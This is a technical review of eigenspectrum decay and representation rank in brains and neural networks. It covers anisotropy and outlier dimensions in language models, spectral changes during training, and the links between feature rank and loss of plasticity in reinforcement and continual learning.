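Gauthaman and colleagues used cross-decomposition on both mouse and human V1, so differences between estimators cannot explain their results. The decay exponent was 1.85 ± 0.11 in humans, far above their 1.19 for mice, and it varied little between individuals in each dataset. They concluded that the exponent is neither universal nor optimal. But the mouse data come from single neurons, while each human voxel combines the activity of many, and this averaging could steepen the spectrum by removing fine patterns.

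In both people and mice, coarser patterns on the cortex had more variance, which grew with roughly the fifth power of spatial scale (5.36 ± 0.32 in people and 5.27 ± 1.14 in mice). In people, scale fell with rank as n^(−0.35), and multiplying 0.35 by 5.36 gives 1.88, close to the measured eigenspectrum exponent of 1.85. For mice, the same reasoning implies that scale falls more slowly, as about n^(−0.23). The two species could therefore share a rule linking variance to scale but have different eigenspectrum exponents, although the mouse estimate is imprecise.

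| Recording | Method | α |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, images | Cross-validated principal component analysis | 1.01 |
| Mouse V1, images | Pospisil and Pillow's estimator, ranks above 10 | 1.20 |
| Mouse V1, images | Cross-decomposition | 1.19 |
| Mouse cortex, no stimulus | Pachitariu and colleagues' revised estimate | 0.7 to 0.85 |
| Human V1, images | Cross-decomposition | 1.85 |
| Human visual cortex, images | Cross-decomposition | 1.6 |

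The exponents in this table vary too much for any one of them to count as the brain-like value. A network with α = 1 matches the original estimate for mouse V1, but later estimates from the same recordings are higher, and human fMRI spectra decay much faster. A fair comparison would use the same images and estimator for the network and the brain and, for fMRI data, would average groups of network units to imitate voxels.

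Even with an exact match, a network and a brain could encode images differently, because their variance could lie along different directions. Comparing the directions is a stronger test. After aligning the responses of different people, the human fMRI study found shared variance over slightly more than two orders of magnitude in rank, with only 766 common images. A 2024 conference paper co-written by Bonner applies the same idea to networks and human visual cortex, and reports shared representations that span thousands of dimensions.

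## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions in language models

Language models also have uneven spectra, but a few coordinates can account for most of the unevenness. These coordinates affect cosine similarity, participation ratio and α differently, so the three measures can give contradictory descriptions of the same layer.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. GPT-2 Small uses 768 numbers per token, and many newer models use several thousand. Each layer updates the hidden states, partly through attention, which adds a weighted average of information from other tokens to each token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token. To compute an eigenspectrum, researchers treat each token, or the last token of each text, as one input.

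### High similarity between unrelated words

Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so it should average 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy and its opposite isotropy.

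But the average cosine can be high even with a flat spectrum, because cosine similarity is measured from the origin, while the covariance matrix describes variation around the mean. Suppose a hidden state has 768 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows the effect of changing one property at a time.

| Change | Average cosine | α, ranks 11 to 700 | Participation ratio |
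|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 768 |
| Every coordinate has mean 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 768 |
| One coordinate always equals 83 | 0.90 | 0 | 767 |
| One coordinate has variance 767 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Variances follow 1/n | 0 | 1 | 32 |

In the second and third rows, the vectors form a narrow cone although their variance is evenly spread. Without centring, the participation ratio would be about 1.2 in both cases. In the fourth row, one coordinate holds half the variance. The participation ratio falls from 768 to 4, yet even a line fitted to all 768 ranks gives an α of only 0.05. The last row has a 1/n spectrum, which cosine similarity does not detect.

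Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, reject average cosine similarity as a measure of isotropy for this reason. They define representations as isotropic when their covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix. By that definition, much of the early evidence for anisotropy showed only that the representations had a nonzero mean.

### Outlier dimensions

Real hidden states have both large means and large variances in a few coordinates, known as outlier dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured their effect by writing cosine similarity as a sum with one term per coordinate:

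$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} .$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The four models they tested all have 768 coordinates.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
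| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Such outlier coordinates also determined which pairs of tokens looked most alike. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the recomputed similarities between tokens explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities.

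The same coordinates had much less effect on some models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted probabilities barely changed. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) worked mainly with BERT-type models and found severe damage instead. These models learn to fill in missing words, and their layers end with layer normalization, which rescales a token's hidden state, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. Kovaleva and colleagues set the factor and bias of the outlier dimensions to zero in every layer. In RoBERTa, this changed only 48 parameters but raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Changing 48 parameters of randomly chosen ordinary dimensions gave a loss of 2.00.

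The two results are compatible. Kovaleva and colleagues altered every layer, so the damage could accumulate. Timkey and van Schijndel altered one layer at a time, and the last layer has no later layers to disrupt. The outlier dimensions are also replaceable. Disabling both of BERT's outlier dimensions after fine-tuning on a sentence-similarity task lowered its score by 44 points, but disabling them before fine-tuning lowered its score by at most 2.9 points on any task.

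Outlier dimensions also occur outside text models. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated the damage caused by disabling outlier dimensions in BERT, then disabled two candidate dimensions in a vision transformer. The vision model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.9% on CIFAR-100 but hardly changed on the easier CIFAR-10. They found no outliers in a protein model or a speech model.

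Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layer of eight newer models, each with 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation was among the most extreme 1% of all activations in the layer. The table gives the models' accuracy at predicting the next token in 50,000 Wikipedia extracts, before and after the researchers set the outliers to zero.

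| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of these models, the outliers push predictions towards common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers in Pythia, it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 extracts. The other dimensions can outweigh this effect when a rarer word fits the context. In seven of the eight models, removing the outliers made the predictions more varied.

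Puccetti and colleagues had found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest this may be because BERT is a different kind of model and the two studies identified outliers differently. Also, most last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, so outliers at different depths may have different functions.

Outlier dimensions are a likely reason why the GPT-2 models in Elimadi's adversarial training experiment had participation ratios below 4 but exponents close to 1.

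### Massive activations

An outlier dimension has extreme values for most tokens, whereas a massive activation is an even larger value that occurs only for particular tokens, often the first one in a text. According to Macocco and colleagues, massive activations can be 1,000 times the mean, and a model typically has four or fewer, mostly in the middle layers.

One such value can distort a spectrum computed over all tokens. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, except that one coordinate equals about 1,000 for the first token of every 512-token text. Over all tokens, that coordinate has a variance of about 1,950, and the participation ratio is about 10. Leaving out the first token of each text raises the ratio to 4,096. Researchers who compare effective rank across layers therefore need to state which tokens they included.

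Massive activations seem to support attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention although they contain little information. A token's attention weights must sum to 1, so the model has to assign them somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the connection between massive activations and sinks in Llama and Qwen models. Before attention, these models normalize each hidden state by its overall size. If a hidden state has one value of 1,000 and 4,095 values of around 1, normalization turns the large value into about 64 and the others into about 0.06. The normalized vector is then nearly the same whatever the text, so other tokens can attend to it consistently.

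*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then make representations less diverse. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single coordinate of the input to a certain feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) controls this step. If that coordinate passes a threshold, the output contains massive activations. Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so the large values persist through the model's middle layers.

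### Proposed causes

The oldest explanation of anisotropy is token frequency. Let $e_i$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token i, $p_i$ the probability that the model gives it, and h the hidden state. If the correct next token is t, the gradient of the loss with respect to $e_i$ is

$$(p_i - 1)\,h \ \text{ for } i = t, \qquad p_i\,h \ \text{ for all other tokens.}$$

Training moves each vector against its gradient, so the correct token's vector moves toward h and all the others move away from h. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so their vectors keep moving in similar directions.

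The optimizer may add to this drift. The gradients above sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the vectors unchanged. Adam, the most common kind of optimizer for language models, divides each update by an estimate of that parameter's usual gradient size, so the updates no longer cancel. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk that identifies this as a major cause. Both explanations apply most directly to the unembedding matrix, and hidden states need not have the same shape.

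Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the outlier coordinates in BERT's hidden states also correlated with how often a token appeared in the training text, most strongly in the middle layers for one outlier and in the early layers for the other. Without the outliers, BERT no longer tended to direct attention to punctuation and special marker tokens. The protein and speech models, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, have no outliers. This is consistent with a role for frequency, but those models differ from BERT in many other ways.

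Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that token frequency cannot fully explain anisotropy. They found high average cosine similarity even in character- and byte-level models, whose vocabularies do not have many rare tokens. Every layer of the speech models they tested averaged at least 0.2. Some vision transformers also had high values, while most convolutional networks did not.

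Their alternative explanation is that attention itself causes anisotropy. When they added the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer block, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. To compute attention, a model derives a query and a key from each token and compares queries with keys. When they followed BERT models through training, they found that the average query and the average key drifted in similar or opposite directions while attention sharpened. If useful attention has to be sharp, training may produce a shared drift as a side effect.

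Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large models in the Pythia family, a set of open models with published training checkpoints, have isotropic embeddings. They attribute this to how training adjusts the final layer normalization. This refutes the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic, though attention may still favour anisotropy in most of them.

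Whether a model appears anisotropic may also depend on the measure. Pythia 12B had 36 outlier dimensions in its last layer by Macocco and colleagues' criterion, more than any other model in their study except Qwen. Godey and colleagues measured average cosine similarity, so their results are clearer evidence of a shared direction than of an uneven covariance spectrum.

A newer explanation starts from the structure of language. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* proposes that hidden states lie near a thin curved surface and that training mostly moves them along it, which keeps strengthening the same few directions. The paper reports that in EuroBERT, Pythia and SmolLM2, later gradients were much stronger along the main directions extracted from early checkpoints than along an equal number of directions off the surface.

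### Does anisotropy do harm?

Early work treated anisotropy as a defect to correct. One method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean from the hidden states and removes the leading principal components, usually one for every 100 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel compared it with standardization, which gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They measured how well cosine similarities matched human ratings of word pairs after each correction. Standardization improved the match in almost every layer, and all-but-the-top generally did too, except in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

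These gains don't show that anisotropy had harmed the models. The researchers changed the vectors only after the models had produced them, so the models' predictions stayed the same. The vectors already contained the information about word meaning, but a few large coordinates had dominated cosine similarity and obscured it.

Rudman and Eickhoff changed the spectrum during training instead. Their isotropy score has a lengthy definition, but for eigenvalues with participation ratio PR in d dimensions it simplifies to

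$$S = \frac{PR - 1}{d - 1},$$

which is 0 when one direction holds all the variance and 1 when the spectrum is flat. They added the penalty λ(1 − S) to the loss while fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks. Positive values of λ flatten the spectrum, and negative values make it more uneven.

Negative values of λ usually gave better results. The best negative setting beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and lost in five. But the average gain was only about a third of a point, and Rudman and Eickhoff tuned two extra settings that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have. The stronger evidence is that performance tended to fall as isotropy rose across the range of λ.

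They also tested an older penalty that reduces average cosine similarity. It moved the mean of the activations but left the isotropy scores at 0.004 to 0.007, equivalent to participation ratios of about 4 to 6 in 768 dimensions. Earlier studies that used this penalty to test the benefits of isotropy therefore probably tested something else.

In most of the nine tasks, the model chooses among a few labels. Neural collapse predicts that a classifier with two or three classes needs only one or two directions, so a penalty that spreads variance across more directions works against this collapse. These results may not apply to pretraining, where the model has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens. Kulkarni and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which restoring isotropy often gave no statistically significant gain, so increasing or decreasing isotropy may have little effect.

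Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tested whether the leading principal directions contain the information a model needs. OLMo-2 7B scored 97.0% on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions. It still scored 96.6% without its top ten directions, but with only those ten it scored 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With only the top 50, it scored 30.8%.

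Different tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the large losses that Macocco and colleagues found. A preference for common words helps a model choose from its whole vocabulary, but it helps much less when the model ranks four given answers. In addition, an outlier dimension with a large but nearly constant value contributes little variance, so it may not be among the leading principal directions.

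### Spectra during pretraining

Li and colleagues also tracked spectra through training, using checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. At each checkpoint, they calculated α and an entropy-based rank from the last layer's hidden states at the final token of each of 15,000 web texts. Using only the final token avoids massive activations on the first token. They computed the entropy from covariance eigenvalues instead of singular values, which gives much lower ranks for the same spectrum.

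The training loss fell steadily, but the spectrum went through three phases:

1. While the learning rate was ramping up, the representations collapsed onto a few directions. Early checkpoints produced repetitive text unrelated to the prompt.
2. The entropy rank then grew two- to threefold and α fell. Li and colleagues call this the entropy-seeking phase.
3. In the compression-seeking phase, the entropy rank fell again and α rose.

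The three-phase pattern appeared in both model families and in intermediate layers. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training, so the full sequence may have more than three phases.

The phases coincided with changes in what the models had learned. To measure memorization, Li and colleagues compared each model's probabilities for answers to TriviaQA questions with those from a lookup program, which finds the longest matching stretch of text in the training data and counts what follows it. About 72% of the matches were at most four tokens long, so the comparison mostly measures knowledge of short phrases. In Pythia models, agreement with the program peaked late in the expansion phase and then levelled off or fell slightly. SciQ accuracy improved in both phases, while most of the gain in TriviaQA accuracy came during compression.

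Across the checkpoints of each model, SciQ accuracy correlated positively with α (0.54 to 0.84) and negatively with entropy rank (−0.62 to −0.89). Garrido and colleagues found the opposite for entropy rank in self-supervised vision models, where higher values usually accompanied better features. But successive checkpoints of one model are not independent. Accuracy tends to rise throughout training, so anything that changes steadily over most of the run will correlate with it. The positive correlation with α also doesn't test whether α = 1 is optimal. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

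They reproduced the phases in a small linear model that learns to classify inputs. It learned the common classes first, and its representation expanded as its predictions for them became more confident. Then it began to separate the rare classes, but it had fewer dimensions than classes and had to reuse existing directions. Because strong directions grow faster, most of the new variance went into the leading one, and the effective rank fell. The model expanded but never compressed when the classes were equally common or when it had about as many dimensions as classes. Language models meet both conditions for compression, since some tokens are far more common than others and vocabularies are much larger than hidden states. The small model offers a plausible mechanism, but it has no attention or normalization, which are central to explanations of outliers.

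### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions. Li and colleagues measured entropy rank across the three stages of this training in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Entropy rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on example responses and again during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Li and colleagues point out that DPO resembles a contrastive method with one negative example, and contrastive training also tends to spread representations out.

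Researchers linked the fall in rank to less varied answers, though nobody has shown that one caused the other. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model was more likely after reinforcement learning than before to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. Reinforcement learning had apparently made good answers more frequent while ruling out some unusual ones that would have worked. Holding the rank constant during reinforcement learning would test more directly whether the fall in rank caused this change.

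Li and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, and tested them on a different dataset, AlpacaFarm. Starting from later checkpoints lowered the loss on Anthropic-HH, but the loss on AlpacaFarm levelled off or rose slightly. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare the two copies' responses. The Anthropic-HH copy won 14% of comparisons when both started from an early checkpoint and 9% when they started from a late one. Li and colleagues describe this as a loss of robustness, meaning greater sensitivity to a change of dataset rather than to an attack. Later checkpoints had higher entropy ranks, but they had also seen more text, so the rank may not have contributed to these results.

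### Comparing separately trained models

Comparing checkpoints from one run can't separate the effect of the spectrum from that of training time, so Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models with different settings. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. The main measure was the entropy rank of the unembedding matrix, which is computed from the spectrum of the weights, but the researchers also examined last-layer hidden states.

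The best models often had high-rank unembedding matrices, but rank predicted performance poorly. Models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised the rank whether or not they improved the model. On unfamiliar text, a model's ordinary loss predicted its performance better than rank did. The entropy rank of the hidden states varied much less between models and did not explain the differences in performance either.

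Small Pythia models get worse late in training, and earlier studies attributed this to a collapse in the rank of the unembedding matrix. To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model that matched Pythia 14M except in how it arranged attention, and neither its rank nor its performance collapsed. Another version, trained on less data with smaller batches, had a very low rank but did not get worse, so low rank alone is not enough to cause the decline.

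Rank was more informative about the effects of quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. The smallest models with very low ranks performed well at full precision but much worse after quantization. In the largest models, the relationship was inconsistent. These results concern robustness to rounding errors in the weights. Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment is more direct evidence about adversarial attacks, although it did not manipulate the spectrum.

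## Feature rank and the loss of the ability to keep learning

Some networks gradually lose the ability to learn, and researchers have often blamed a fall in the rank of their features. The problem arises in continual learning, where a network must keep adapting to new tasks or changing data. After enough changes, many networks learn a new task less well than a freshly initialized network would. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it learned earlier.

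Feature rank and plasticity often decline together. But some networks keep learning with a lower rank than networks that fail, and raising the rank does not reliably restore learning.

### Moving targets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, to choose actions that earn reward. It gives the network changing targets even when the game stays the same. Many agents use a value network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. If the action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the training target for Q(s, a) is

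$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') ,$$

where γ is slightly below 1. This use of the network's own estimates as targets is known as bootstrapping. Suppose γ is 0.99, an action earns 1 point, and the network values the best next action at 10. The target is then 10.9. If the network later raises its estimate for the next action to 20, the target for the first action becomes 20.8. The inputs change too, because a better player reaches parts of the game that a beginner never sees.

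### The 99% rank

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the rank of the last hidden layer's activations. They sort the singular values of the feature matrix and count how many of the largest are needed to reach 99% of their sum:

$$\min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\} .$$

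*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) squares the singular values first, so it counts the directions needed for 99% of the variance. The two counts can differ widely. The table compares them with the participation ratio and entropy rank for 512 features whose eigenvalues fall as n^(−2), so their singular values fall as n^(−1).

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Singular values needed for 99% of their sum | 479 |
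| Entropy rank | 117 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | 54 |
| Participation ratio | 2.5 |

By the first measure, this layer uses almost all of its dimensions, even though two directions hold 76% of the variance.

### How bootstrapping lowers rank

Kumar and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, training value networks on recorded Atari games without letting them play. After an initial period, the rank fell steeply, often to between 20 and 100 for 512 features. For a pure power law, a rank of 54 would require eigenvalues that fall as n^(−4), so these spectra had lost most of their tails. Scores generally fell along with the rank. Four times as much data did not prevent the decline, and in agents that collected their own data, more training steps between observations made it happen sooner.

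They call this implicit under-parameterization, because a large network comes to behave like one with few parameters. Several control experiments suggest that bootstrapping is the cause. The rank still fell when they reinitialized the network before each round of targets, and when they evaluated a fixed policy instead of improving it. The rank did not collapse when the network learned from the total rewards the agent had actually received.

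Their first theoretical model treats each round of bootstrapping as a regression that stops before it fits its targets fully. Let R be the rewards, P the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs, and A the shrinkage caused by stopping early. If the estimates start at zero, then after k rounds they are

$$Q_k = A\,M_k R, \qquad M_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (\gamma P A)^j .$$

In the simplest case, γPA multiplies each direction by a number s between 0 and γ. After one round, $M_k$ gives every direction a weight of 1. With more rounds, the weight approaches 10 for a direction with s = 0.9 but only 1.11 for one with s = 0.1. The weights become more uneven, and the matrix's rank can fall. But the ratio between two weights cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) in this case, which is 100 when γ = 0.99, so this mechanism explains a gradual decline better than a sudden collapse to a few directions.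 It also applies to the map from rewards to values, not to the features themselves.

A second model, a deep linear network, does describe the features. Gradient descent makes its large singular values grow faster than its small ones, and the resulting loss of rank can accumulate over successive rounds. The risk is greatest when the targets are close to the current estimates, because the network can then fit them with few new directions.

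### Capacity loss

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) tested more directly whether networks could still learn. They took networks at different points in training, trained each on new random targets for a fixed number of steps, and measured the remaining error. Capacity loss is an increase in this error between earlier and later points in the original training.

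In one experiment, researchers replaced the labels of 1,000 handwritten digits with the outputs of a random network, then changed that network 30 times. Small networks became worse at fitting each new set of targets, while networks with about a million parameters improved. The researchers also copied three kinds of Atari agent at different points in training and trained the copies on random targets for 50,000 steps. In most games, copies made later in training did modestly worse on average.

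Lyle and colleagues measure rank by dividing the feature matrix by the square root of the number of inputs and counting the singular values above a fixed threshold. Unlike the 99% rank, this measure depends on the scale of the activations. With a threshold of 0.01, singular values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on give a rank of 99. Dividing all activations by 10 lowers the rank to 9, although the spectrum keeps the same shape. Lyle and colleagues wanted this property because features can shrink toward zero when rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, several agents' ranks collapsed.

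They argue that a high enough rank is necessary for learning but not sufficient. In games where Rainbow, a strong agent, played worse than people, low-rank agents scored less than half the human average. In a version of Pong with rare rewards, one agent began to improve only after its rank had recovered. That is the order one would expect if low rank blocked learning, but it comes from a single run.

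### Long sequences of tasks

Loss of plasticity also occurs without reinforcement learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two ImageNet classes apart. Accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was close to or below that of a linear classifier. In another experiment, an 18-layer ResNet learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, with the old classes kept in the training data. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all the classes.

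Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces a hidden unit that contributes little. It scores each unit by a running average of the size of its activation times the total size of its outgoing weights. The new unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set to zero so that it does not disturb what the network has learned. Its score therefore also starts at zero, so the method exempts it from replacement for a set number of updates. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, which eliminated the loss of plasticity and kept the rank high. The "stable rank" reported for that experiment is the 99% rank, not the usual measure of that name.

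A comparison of other methods used 800 versions of the handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels rearranged differently, and measured rank with the entropy rank.

| Method | Entropy rank compared with plain training | Loss of plasticity compared with plain training |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty on weights | Lower | Less |
| Shrink and Perturb | Lower | Almost none |
| Dropout | Similar | More |
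| Online normalization | Higher at first, then lower | More in later tasks |
| Adam optimizer | Much lower | Much more |

Shrink and Perturb reduces all weights slightly and adds random noise to them. It almost eliminated the loss of plasticity even though the network's rank was lower than with plain training, so a fall in rank cannot be the whole explanation. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without much change in rank, weight size or the number of dead units, which output zero for every input and so receive no gradient and stop learning.

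### Collapse in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a policy network, which assigns a probability to each action, by making several passes over each batch of experience. To prevent sudden changes, it stops encouraging an action in a given state once the action's probability has risen by a set fraction, such as 20%. This should protect the policy from collapse.

Moalla and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games and on four simulated-robot tasks, each with two activation functions. The policy network's rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot settings. Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks, and more passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier. In collapsed policies, the last hidden layer was dead, so the action probabilities were nearly equal and did not change with the state.

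Low rank can disable PPO's safeguard against large policy changes because an update for one state also changes the policy in others. Suppose only one feature still works, with a value of 1 in state x and 0.5 in state y, and two actions start with equal probability. Updates from x stop raising the first action's probability once it reaches 0.6 there, but updates from y continue because the probability in y is still about 0.55. These updates change the shared weights, so by the time the probability in y reaches 0.6, the probability in x has risen to 0.69, 38% above its starting value.

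Moalla and colleagues found a link between rank and how far the policy exceeded its limits only when the rank was near collapse. At higher ranks, they found no significant correlation. On Atari, trouble began at single-digit ranks. The size of the last hidden layer's inputs grew throughout training, starting before the rank fell, so it may give earlier warning.

### When the correlation disappears

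In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the link between the 99% rank and performance across many more settings. Higher rank correlated with better Atari scores when they used one algorithm and a narrow range of learning rates. The correlation disappeared when they added other models and widened the range of settings.

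The link between rank and score depended heavily on the activation function. On the game Gravitar, ReLU networks with a rank above the median had normalized scores 1.15 higher than the rest, but the difference for tanh networks was only 0.19. On Asterix, the difference was 0.09 for ReLU and 0.01 for tanh. Gulcehre and colleagues call these differences treatment effects, but they sorted networks by rank instead of setting it, so other differences between the networks could explain them. Dead units are one possible explanation, since they lower the rank of ReLU networks and also stop them from learning.

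A low rank can also mean opposite things at different stages of training. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases. The rank first falls abruptly, without harm, while the network learns simple behaviour. It then rises as the agent learns more complex behaviour, and in some runs it later collapses along with the scores. After 20 million training steps, networks with low learning rates had low ranks because they were still in the first phase, while those with high learning rates had low ranks because they had reached the third. These cases look the same in a single measurement, so a warning system would have to track the rank over time. In a separate test, an agent trained to imitate recorded actions had a higher rank than a value-based agent but was less robust to random perturbations.

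Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, looked for a statistic that would track plasticity across tasks. They trained 128 agents on simple problems built from image datasets and tested how well each could fit random targets. Feature rank, weight rank, weight size and the number of inactive units each correlated positively with plasticity in some problems and negatively in others. The sign for feature rank depended on how the task gave rewards. They conclude that none of these statistics is a robust cause. Higher rank therefore does not always help, but a very low rank could still cause failure in some tasks while other causes dominate elsewhere.

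### Raising the rank

A better test of causation is to raise the rank and see whether learning improves. Kumar and colleagues added the penalty

$$\sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2 ,$$

which evens out the largest and smallest singular values of the features. In offline training, it improved the standard value-based agent, DQN, on all 16 Atari games tested, by a median of 74.5%. For CQL, an agent designed for offline learning, it helped on 11 of 16 games, and the median gain was 14.1%. When agents collected their own data, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. The researchers say that the penalty treats a symptom. It also falls when all activations shrink, so some of the benefit may come from smaller features instead of higher rank.

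Lyle and colleagues (2022) tested a regularizer, InFeR, that adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to keep reproducing scaled-up versions of their initial values. InFeR tended to raise feature rank and improved Rainbow on average over 57 Atari games, with a large gain on Montezuma's Revenge. As a control, they gave the last layer more directions to work with by adding features from a separate random network, but this brought no improvement. InFeR therefore seems to work by changing how the whole network learns, and the higher rank may be a by-product.

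Results for PPO are similar. Moalla and colleagues penalized changes in the last hidden layer's inputs between successive policies. This raised the rank and prevented collapse in two games, but it also reduced dead units and the growth of those inputs. Resetting the Adam optimizer's running averages also raised the rank on Atari but did not prevent collapse. Sharing hidden layers between the policy and value networks lowered the highest ranks in the same two games but reduced the risk of collapse. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing made both rank and performance collapse.

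### Curvature as an alternative

Several researchers have studied the Hessian rather than the features. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) found that networks lose directions of curvature as they lose plasticity, including in settings that earlier explanations did not cover.

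Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, explain why this would slow learning. As in the regression theory of Agrawal and colleagues, gradient descent is slow along directions with small eigenvalues. In a linear approximation of the network with learning rate η, the fraction of the error that remains along a direction with curvature λ after K steps is

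$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^K .$$

With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps per task, training reduces the error along a direction with curvature 0.69 to 0.1% of its initial value, but with a tenth of that curvature, 50% of the error remains. If most directions are nearly flat when a task begins, the network can correct only errors that lie along the remaining directions. On the ImageNet tasks, networks that started a task with more directions above a curvature threshold reached higher accuracy on it.

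Feature rank has a limited role in this account because it does not reflect losses of curvature rank that come from the gradients. A standard approximation builds each layer's curvature matrix from two smaller matrices, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients flowing back to it, and its rank is the product of their ranks. With an activation rank of 100 and a gradient rank of 10, the curvature has rank 1,000. If the gradient rank falls to 2, the curvature rank falls to 200, even though the features have not changed.

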